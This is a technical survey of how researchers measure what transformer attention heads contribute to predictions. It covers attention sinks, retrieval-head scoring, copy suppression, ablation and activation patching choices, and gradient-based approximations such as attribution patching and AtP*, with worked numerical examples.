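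Contribution weights don't measure a token's effect on a logit. Suppose one token adds (4, 0) to a layer's output and another adds (0, 2), so the output is (4, 2). Each token's contribution weight is the dot product of its vector with the output, divided by the output's squared length, which is 20. The weights are therefore 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2. If the answer's unembedding direction is (0, 1) and the scale is 1, the first token contributes 0 to the logit and the second contributes 2. Contribution weights are useful for studying what an attention layer passes on to the rest of the network. Measuring effects on the logits for "Mary" and "John" requires projecting onto their unembedding directions instead.

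### Attention sinks

Sinks are the most common reason attention maps mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives on average 71% of a head's attention but accounts for only 14% of the attention layer's output. (The table in *Contribution Weights* gives identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The usual explanation is that the head puts the leftover weight on the first token, whose value vector is short, so that weight adds little to the output. Token A in the example above is a sink.

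Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks are more than a place to discard attention. The first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, whereas the others have cosines of about +0.2 with one another. To test whether this small vector matters, they shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30 without changing the attention weights. Over 128 sequences, the model's predictions got steadily worse as the vector shrank, which would be surprising if the sink only discarded attention.

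They propose that the opposing direction cancels noise. Many small attention weights on irrelevant words would otherwise add up to a drift in the direction those words share. In their geometric model, the length of a head's output is roughly

‖o‖ ≈ √(a² s² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)² κ²)

where a is the attention on the sink, s the length of its value vector, κ the typical length of what the other tokens write together, and γ the dot product between the two. Take s = 0.5, κ = 1 and γ = −0.1. With all attention on the sink the output has length 0.50, but with 76% on the sink it has length 0.41. A head can therefore be quietest while it still attends to other words.

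That result is limited evidence for active cancellation, because the minimum is still at 80% attention, with a length of 0.45, when γ is 0 and the sink opposes nothing. The opposing direction only deepens the dip. The shrinking experiment is better evidence that sinks matter, but it doesn't show that cancellation is the reason, since the model was trained with that vector present and could depend on it in other ways.

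### Finding the heads that retrieve an answer

The difference between what a head attends to and what it writes matters when researchers look for retrieval heads, which bring information from a long text into the answer. In the standard test, from a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, researchers hide a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask the model about it. A head gets credit whenever the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model generates next.

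This works for copying but fails when the answer requires some interpretation. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that points towards "Yuki", the person the question is about. Gema and colleagues applied the standard test to NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions, and the best head's average score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal questions.

Their own measure, Logit-Contribution Scoring, starts from the per-source contribution φ_j = u_y · (a_j W_O v_j), where u_y is the unembedding direction of the correct token. With n tokens in the needle and N in the whole context, the score at one step is

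Σ φ_j over the needle − n / (N − n) · Σ φ_j over everything else

The second sum is scaled down to the needle's length, so a head that favours the answer equally from every position scores zero. The final score averages over all steps at which the model generates a correct answer token, counting only questions the model answers reasonably well.

In a made-up example from the paper, a 12-token needle sits in 3,000 tokens of context. The needle contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's score is about 4.5, which is very high, even though more than nine tenths of its total contribution comes from outside the needle. The score measures how concentrated a head's support for the answer is in the right passage, so ranking heads by overall DLA score could give quite different results.

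To check the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads in six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They disabled a head by replacing its query with an average one, which makes its attention nearly uniform. They then measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 new questions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads working. With 50 disabled it scored as follows:

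| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| Same contrast, attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Standard test on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Standard test on NoLiMa questions | 0.337 |

Removing up to 50 randomly chosen heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Removing the 50 heads that Logit-Contribution Scoring ranked highest reduced the score to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

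The second row is the most informative because it separates the two differences between Logit-Contribution Scoring and the standard test. Logit-Contribution Scoring measures what heads write, and it compares the needle with the rest of the text. The control in this row keeps the comparison but replaces φ_j with the attention weight a_j. On Qwen3-8B, it closes half the gap between 0.292 and 0.000, so about half of the advantage does not depend on what the heads write.

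The control gave mixed results on the other models. Including the written vector helped on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference on Qwen3-14B and OLMo. On Gemma-3-27B, attention-only scoring did better. Disabling its top 20 heads left the model at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by Logit-Contribution Scoring. The tuned-lens correction closed much of the gap, but only when Gema and colleagues disabled many heads, so the limits of direct projection can't fully explain the gap. Attention is sometimes better for identifying which heads matter, even though it doesn't measure what they write.

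Disabling the selected heads may be a circular test of retrieval, because the method selects heads that push towards the answer. Removing them is bound to lower the answer's logit, whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the needle. The models' answers hardly changed. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and disabling such a head should, if anything, help. A more convincing control would disable heads with an equally large positive contribution to the answer from outside the needle.

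Other results make it less likely that the top heads are important for everything. With the same heads disabled, the models could still add, subtract and recall facts such as which country Paris is in. On two other long-text benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. The results were less clear outside the Qwen family. On one of those benchmarks, disabling the heads identified by the standard literal test lowered the scores of both Gemma models and OLMo more than disabling the top heads did.

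The evidence is about groups of heads. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time, inserting each head's activation from a run with the needle into a run without it. Only two of the ten most influential heads in Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten by Logit-Contribution Scoring, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B. So the researchers describe the top-scoring heads as important collectively, and don't claim that each one is important by itself.

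### Attending to a word in order to suppress it

Some heads attend most strongly to the word whose logit they lower. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. At the final position, head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and writing a vector that lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

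The head's output has a negative projection onto the unembedding direction of "love", so the head suppresses the word. Neither attention weights nor contribution weights show this. An attention map would show a thick line from the final position to "love", which could be misread as the head promoting it. The contribution weight of "love" could be misread the same way, since it is close to 1, but it is high because nearly all of the head's output comes from "love", which therefore determines the output's direction.

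A head's DLA score also depends on which logit is measured. Suppose "love" has a probability of 50% and "war" 20%, and the head only lowers the logit of "love" by 1. This raises the probability of "war" to about 29%, but the head's DLA score is 0 on the logit of "war" alone. Its score is 1 on the logit of "war" minus the logit of "love".

Most of the head's effect on the model's loss travels directly to the logits, so projection is a suitable way to study it. McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights, without running it on text. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. They then gave the head a query representing the prediction of a single token. In 95.72% of cases, the token in the vocabulary that received the most attention was the predicted one. A head that just matches similar vectors might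 also pass this second test, but the match was much weaker when the query represented a token that was present rather than predicted.

These tests use idealised inputs. On ordinary web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78.24% of the time. McDougall and colleagues also isolated copy suppression in the head's direct output. They kept only what the head wrote from the 5% of source tokens the model was most inclined to predict, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. The filtered head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect, measured as the average change in the model's output probabilities when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its mean. The remaining 23.1% could come from other functions or from copy suppression that the filter removed.

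Over ordinary text, head 10.7 reduces the model's loss by lowering the logit of a likely word, because a word that has just appeared is easy to overpredict. This also makes the model less overconfident. On narrow tasks the suppression often looks like a malfunction, as in the indirect object task, where the head lowers the logit of the correct name. If an earlier head stops promoting a word, head 10.7 has less to suppress, and this is one source of self-repair.

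There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 medium, the test on queries and keys picked out two heads most clearly, and both were among the three that most strongly suppress the correct name in the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker instances in the Pythia models. They did not work out the mechanism in any of these models in as much detail as they did for head 10.7.

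## Removing or replacing a head's output

Projection measures what a head adds directly to the logits, but not how its output affects them through later layers. To include those indirect effects, researchers run the model twice on the same text. In the first run, they leave the model unchanged and record a metric, such as the logit difference. In the second, they replace the head's output with a substitute and recompute every later component. The change in the metric is the head's total effect. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way takes 144 extra runs on each batch of prompts.

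The result depends on the substitute. Take a head whose output h reaches the logits only directly, and hold the final scale S fixed. Replacing h with a vector a lowers the logit difference by

ũ · (h − a) / S

where ũ is the answer's unembedding direction minus the alternative's, adjusted for normalisation as before. If a is zero, this is the head's DLA score. Suppose the score is 2 on the current prompt, 1.5 on average over many prompts, and −1 on one unrelated prompt. Then zeroing the head lowers the logit difference by 2, inserting its average output lowers it by 0.5, and inserting its output from the unrelated prompt lowers it by 3. Each number compares the head with a different alternative.

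### Choosing the substitute

Zeroing a head's output requires no data, but zero is an arbitrary value. A head may write roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that vector as a constant offset. Zeroing removes this offset along with what the head contributes for the particular prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why zeroing gave them noisy results, and they used averages instead.

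Replacing a head's output with its average over a set of prompts removes only the information that varies across those prompts. An average over sentences from the indirect object task still retains the information that a name occurs twice, because this is true of every sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different random names. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

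A head's average output may be a vector that the head never writes. For example, a head that writes one of two opposite vectors, depending on the text, has an average near zero. Using the head's output from a randomly chosen prompt avoids this problem, but that output can contain specific information that is false for the current text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm spoofing, as distinct from deletion, the loss of information the head supplied. Suppose a model chooses between two names based entirely on one head's output. If we delete the head's information, the model should give each name a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If we instead insert the head's output from a sentence with the other answer, the model becomes certain of the wrong name and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can also produce a combination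 of signals that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results.

Researchers can limit spoofing by taking the substitute output from a counterfactual prompt, which shares most of its words with the original but changes the relevant ones. This keeps the head's output consistent with the rest of the sentence. However, the substitute depends on the original prompt and may still contain useful information about it. Researchers also have to design suitable counterfactuals for every task.

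Li and Janson propose a constant, a*, chosen to do as little damage as possible:

a* = the a that minimises the average KL divergence between the original and altered predictions

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds a*, the constant substitute with the lowest expected loss. No substitute that is independent of the prompt can do better on average, because a random substitute's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, and the best constant's expected loss is no higher than that average.

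They compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task:

| Substitute | Mean KL divergence | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on a random task prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
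| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Output on a counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant would have avoided almost 90% of the damage caused by zeroing it. Zeroing also ranks the components quite differently from the counterfactual method.

Li and Janson attribute the whole excess over the optimal constant to spoofing because their definition of importance counts only information about the particular prompt. But a head might write the same signal on every prompt, such as "the next word is a name", and the optimal constant can reproduce that signal. The head would then score zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. Replacing the head's output with its average has the same limitation. A low score therefore means only that the head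 supplies little that varies between these prompts.

### Restoring a head and damaging it

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a contrasting prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model runs once on each prompt, then a third time on the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the landmark.

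The copying can go in either direction. Call the sentence with the answer we care about clean, and the contrasting one corrupted. Restoring a head, also called denoising, means putting its clean output into the corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. Damaging it, or noising, means putting its corrupted output into the clean run to see whether the right answer survives. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show that these can give opposite results. Components A and B both feed component C, and C determines the answer:

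| | Restore A alone | Damage A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs only one of them | Answer restored | No effect |

Restoring a head's clean output tests whether that output is enough to recover the answer, while damaging it tests whether the model needs it to keep the answer. If the answer needs two components together, restoring only one changes nothing, even though that one is essential. *PatchLens* therefore isn't justified in concluding from an unchanged answer that the relevant information lies elsewhere.

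A head can matter even when damaging it has no effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, one at a time, and most removals made little difference. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either may have a small effect while removing both has a large one. Later heads can also change their behaviour to compensate for a missing one.

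Restoration tends to favour late components. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". When the corrupted prompt contains random words, restoring only the neuron recovers "Prize", because its clean output already includes the information the head copied. Restoring only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Damaging either one breaks the prediction. Similarly, restoring a late head at the final position can be enough to recover an answer that several earlier heads computed.

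Calling a component "sufficient" also assumes whatever the two prompts have in common. If we contrast "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a question about a political leader or make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

The choice of contrast can make an experiment miss even the most important heads in the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that copy the right name to the output, and called them Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda restored heads one at a time after changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected only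 one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they replaced the first "John" and the "Mary" with random names, they detected all three in nearly every version of the experiment.

They also corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. This needs no second prompt, but it can push the model into states that normal text never produces. On clean sentences, the Name Mover Heads' average attention weight on the right name was 0.58. With noise on the second "John", it fell to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. Head 0.10 also appeared harmful on two of the three metrics, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

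Li and Janson erased the subject of factual prompts, such as "Eiffel Tower", in GPT-2 XL with either noise or an optimised constant, then restored five consecutive attention layers at the final position. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The higher peak may partly result from the training of the constant, which minimised the probability still missing after restoration. That would not explain the fall in the middle layers, so the constant does seem to distinguish more clearly between layers that matter and layers that don't.

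### One position or all of them

Each head writes an output at every position, and a researcher can replace one of these outputs or all of them. Wang and colleagues count each head at each position as a separate unit. The 26 heads in their account of the indirect object task, counted only at the positions where they matter, make up 1.1% of these units. To find the heads that write the answer, they altered outputs only at the last word of the prompt, "to". Zhang and Nanda replaced each head's output at every position, and Li and Janson did so at every position except the first.

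Altering a head at every position also detects heads that matter only at an earlier position, such as the second "John". But if a head helps at one position and hurts at another, the two effects may offset each other and produce only a small change.

Altering a head's output only at the final position is the right way to find heads that act where the model makes its prediction, though it measures their direct and indirect effects together. Altering the output at every position shows whether the model's prediction on this text depends on the head, but not at which positions the head matters.

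The first position needs separate treatment, because many heads use it as an attention sink. In Li and Janson's setup, this position holds the same padding token in every prompt, so a head's output there carries no information about the text. Zeroing that output could disrupt the model without removing anything relevant to the task.

Averaging a head's output separately at each position causes problems when prompts vary in length. If only one prompt in the sample has a 21st token, the average at position 21 is that prompt's own output, so replacing the output with the average changes nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

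### Choosing a metric

Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 3, and that the model is choosing between just two tokens. The other metrics depend on how confident the model was beforehand:

| Probability of right token before | After | Change in log-probability | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | −0.17 | Still right |
| 60% | 7% | −2.16 | Right to wrong |
| 1% | 0.05% | −2.99 | Still wrong |

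The logit difference changes by the same amount each time, but accuracy changes only in the middle case. Log-probability works well until the right token is already very likely. Then it can barely rise, and a substantial loss of confidence lowers it only slightly. Unlike the logit difference, it also counts the effect of heads that promote names in general.

Measuring the change in the right answer's probability can miss heads that push against that answer, because probability can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", the right name's average probability was 3%, so restoring a suppressing head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Restoring head 11.10, which suppresses the right name, lowered it by 2.2 points, short of their detection threshold of 2.7. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.05%, and this metric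 missed both head 11.10 and head 10.7. The logit difference detected both heads in both experiments.

Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration. Suppressing heads should be easier to detect with probability when heads are damaged in the clean run, because the probability starts at about 49% there and damaging a suppressing head can raise it visibly.

The KL divergence is useful when there is no obvious rival token, since it compares the full set of predictions. But it is never negative, so helpful and harmful heads both get positive scores, and it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

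### An audit of single-head ablation

The preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports an error in an existing ablation program. GPT-2 small's code joins the 12 heads' averaged value vectors, each 64 numbers long, and multiplies the result by one output matrix. The program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after this multiplication, as if the block still belonged to one head, but by then every number can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

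Suppose two heads produce one number each, 3 and 1, and an output matrix returns their sum and difference, (4, 2). The first head contributes (3, 3) and the second contributes (1, −1), so removing the first head leaves (1, −1). Zeroing the first number of the output instead leaves (0, 2), which removes the first number of each head's contribution and keeps the second.

Huang compared the wrong and right methods of zeroing a head on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. Each head's score was the drop in the fourth word's log-probability after zeroing that head. Across the 144 heads, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was in the top five for both. The wrong method gives no error message, so the code needs testing. Huang's tests confirm that the program zeroes exactly the requested slice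 before the output matrix, leaves the other slices alone, and reproduces the original predictions once the intervention is removed.

A correct intervention also needs a metric with room to change. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy can't fall any further on the additions, and on the copying problems it can stay high even when the model becomes much less confident. The mean log-probability of the right word when copying was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, so the log-probability had plenty of room to fall.

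Choosing the top five of 144 heads tends to favour those whose scores happened to be high on the prompts used for selection. Huang therefore selected heads on 100 prompts and measured their effects on another 100. The five were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Huang removed each head separately, so this average doesn't show the effect of removing all five at once.

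Huang compared this figure with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. The same-layer comparison matters because early heads might score highly whatever they do, since their output feeds into every later layer. No set of either kind matched the selected heads, giving p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

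It is much less clear whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. Zeroing one of them also lowered the log-probability of the right sum, by about 0.27 nats on average. Their average effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the five heads still had a larger effect than both control groups, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

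The addition task is a poor control because the model can't do it. The model's log-probability on addition may mostly reflect how readily it produces numbers, so a task it performs well would be more informative. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did affect copying more than addition (p = 0.001), so the failure to show specificity may not extend to all models.

Huang doesn't claim that the five heads carry out the copying. Three of them are in layer 0, and zeroing those could disturb a lot of later processing. Huang tested only zeroing, on two closely related models and with one split of the prompts. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages, or with outputs from other prompts, would show how much of the effect comes from zeroing itself.

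### Pruning by ablation loss

Ablation scores can also guide the removal of weights to make a model smaller. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) set each head's output to zero before the output matrix and measure how much the loss rises on a set of reasoning problems. They repeat this on three or five subsets of the problems and take the median, because removing a head sometimes causes a very large rise in loss on a few problems. They rescale the scores to between 1 and 10, multiply the size of each attention weight by its head's score, and delete the weights with the smallest products. For MLP weights, they use the average score of the heads in the same layer.

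Sheth and colleagues mainly compare their method with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size multiplied by the size of their inputs. With 20% of the weights deleted, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.8% on a set of science questions using their method and 43.9% using Wanda. On school mathematics, it scored 65.4% using their method and 72.1% using Wanda. When their method deleted half the weights, the model's general ability to predict text collapsed, which they attribute to their crude treatment of the MLP layers.

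This is weak evidence that the head scores are accurate. There was no comparison with the same method using equal or shuffled scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed. Some results are also odd. With Wanda, Llama did better at mathematics after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. Mistral, the other model tested, did better on the science questions with 50% of its weights deleted than with 10%, whichever method was used to select them.

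Scoring heads this way also takes a lot of compute. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on the smaller of the two calibration sets, with 384 problems, takes about 390,000 model runs. Gradient methods can estimate the same effects with far fewer runs.

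## Estimating every head's effect from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every head and every prompt. Attribution patching, an approximation proposed by Neel Nanda, would replace the roughly 390,000 runs on Llama-3-8B with 384 forward and 384 backward passes. The reduction is even greater for smaller components such as neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla processes a 1,024-token prompt.

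### One backward pass for all heads

Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, h a head's output on the original prompt, and h′ the substitute. Exact patching measures M(h′) − M(h), with everything after the head recomputed. Attribution patching estimates this change as

(h′ − h) · g, where g = ∂M/∂h

The gradient g is the rate at which M changes with each entry of h. The estimate would be exact if M were linear in the head's output. M isn't linear, so the estimate is reliable only when h′ is close to h or the later layers respond almost linearly.

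Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives g for every head at every position in one backward pass. Computing h and h′ takes two forward passes, one per prompt, or only one if the substitute is zero or a stored average. To estimate the effect of restoring a head instead of damaging it, researchers take the gradient from the corrupted run.

Because the estimate is linear, a head's score for all positions is the sum of its scores at each position. The same run therefore shows how much of a head's score comes from the final position. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each score before averaging over prompts so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The resulting average doesn't show whether the head helps or hurts.

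### Head importance and DLA as special cases

Researchers were already using almost the same score to prune models. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in the intact model, and measure how sensitive the loss L is to ξ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂ξ = h · ∂L/∂h

Setting ξ to 0 removes the head, and the linear estimate of the resulting change in loss is −h · ∂L/∂h. This is attribution patching with the loss as the metric and zero as the substitute. Michel and colleagues ignore the sign of this estimate. They also normalise the scores within each layer, which makes them less suitable for comparing heads in different layers.

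DLA is another special case. If the gradient includes only the direct route from the final position to the logits, with the scale S frozen, then g = ũ/S. The estimated effect of zeroing the head is then −ũ · h/S, which is its DLA score with the sign reversed. The full gradient adds the routes through later heads and MLP layers, so it can also score heads that write only at earlier positions.

The full gradient also accounts for changes in S, which can make the estimate better or worse. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the final vector was (7, 1, 5, 5), and the gradient of the logit difference with S free to change is (0.116, −0.212, −0.060, −0.060). It gives these estimates:

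| | Gradient, S frozen | Gradient, S free | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove head A | −1.20 | −0.61 | −1.20 |
| Remove head B | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.43 |

Head A supplies so much of the final vector that a linear estimate of the change in scale is badly wrong. Nanda recommends freezing the scale when patching large components. Kramár and colleagues expected freezing it to help, particularly for the residual stream, but left testing this to later work.

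### Saturated attention

With only two positions to attend to, a softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. At a difference of 8, the first position gets a weight of 0.9997, and the sigmoid's slope is only 0.000335. Moving the difference to 0 changes the weight by −0.50, but the gradient predicts a change of −8 × 0.000335, or about −0.003. A patch that halves the attention on a position would therefore appear to do almost nothing in this estimate.

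Patching in the opposite direction overestimates the effect. When the difference is 0, the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that moving the difference to 8 will add 2 to the weight, which can't exceed 1. A component can therefore look negligible or far too important, depending on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues address this in their improved method, AtP*, which scores each head's query, key, value and output separately. When it replaces a query or key, it recomputes the softmax to get the new attention weights a′_j and uses the gradient only for what follows:

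Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) · ∂M/∂a_j

In the sigmoid example, the correction gives the right change in weight, −0.50. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. For a Pythia-12B prompt about which country Barcelona is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in ranking the attention components.

The correction applies only when the researcher replaces a query or key directly. If the researcher replaces an earlier head's output, and this changes a later head's query, the estimate still uses the near-zero gradient of the later head's saturated softmax. Saturation can therefore still distort scores for whole head outputs.

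### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Suppose a head's direct effect on the logit difference is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of +0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. If it overestimates it by 10%, the estimated total is −0.045, so the head appears to lower the logit difference when it actually raises it.

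AtP* reduces this problem with GradDrop, which recomputes the scores once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values and divides by L − 1. Suppose the head with the estimate of 0.0025 is in a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11, or about 0.093.

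That is nearly twice the true total, so GradDrop's estimate is inaccurate, but the head now ranks high enough that a researcher might test it exactly. Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation had caused the low scores that GradDrop raised for neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had a different cause.

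GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. It helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but when averaging over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components.

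### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end with the average slope between the two activations. In the saturated example, the slopes at 7.2, 5.6, 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8 average 0.0624. Multiplying this average by −8 gives −0.50, which is almost exactly right.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao et al., 2020) applied the idea to attention weights, averaging gradients as the weights grow from 0 to their actual values. Pruning heads by these scores preserved accuracy much better than pruning by the accuracy lost when each head is removed alone, and about as well as pruning by a score based on a single gradient. The removal-based scores may have done worse partly because accuracy is such a coarse metric.

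*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs by running the model on blends of the original and contrasting prompts' embeddings. With five blends, it needs about five times as many backward passes as attribution patching, however many components it scores. But all the heads' outputs change along this path, so even with many steps, the estimate for one head need not match the effect of patching that head alone.

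Moving one head at a time would fix this, but it takes too much computation to be practical. With ten steps, Llama-3.1-8B would need 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, while exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes. This version is still useful for studying errors in other estimates.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction's score backwards through the network and divides it among components by fixed rules for each type of layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) multiplies h′ − h by the coefficient these rules produce instead of the gradient. The rules treat attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, and simplify the activation functions in MLP layers. RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. On 100 pairs of indirect object sentences, the correlation with exact patching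 for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. Gains for attention outputs were smaller across the eight models tested. Because RelP holds attention weights constant, it omits any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend.

### Accuracy on individual heads

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates for single heads with exact patching. They argue that most of the error comes from the non-linear response of later layers, and they correct for it with a second-order term:

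(h′ − h) · g + ½ (h′ − h)ᵀ H (h′ − h)

H contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the head's output, so the added term accounts for how the gradient itself changes along the patch. A multi-step version divides the patch into smaller moves and recomputes both terms at each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

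| Model and task | Plain gradient | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Per-head integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
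| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

A single second-order step usually helps, but on Pythia-410M it overshoots and doubles the error. It also wouldn't help much with severe saturation. In the sigmoid example, it moves the predicted change in weight from −0.003 to −0.013, still far from the actual −0.50, because the curve's second derivative is also near zero there.

The remaining errors on factual prompts are puzzling. Per-head integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on the indirect object task in Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that the estimates differ from the reference values for some reason other than the approximation, such as numerical precision or a difference in what the two procedures patch.

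The five-step correction also takes more compute per head than exact patching. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for the correction, while exact patching needs one forward pass. The correction saves compute only if one calculation covers many heads at once. Zhang and Wang describe such a calculation, but its second-order term includes interactions between the changes to different heads, which patching a single head doesn't involve.

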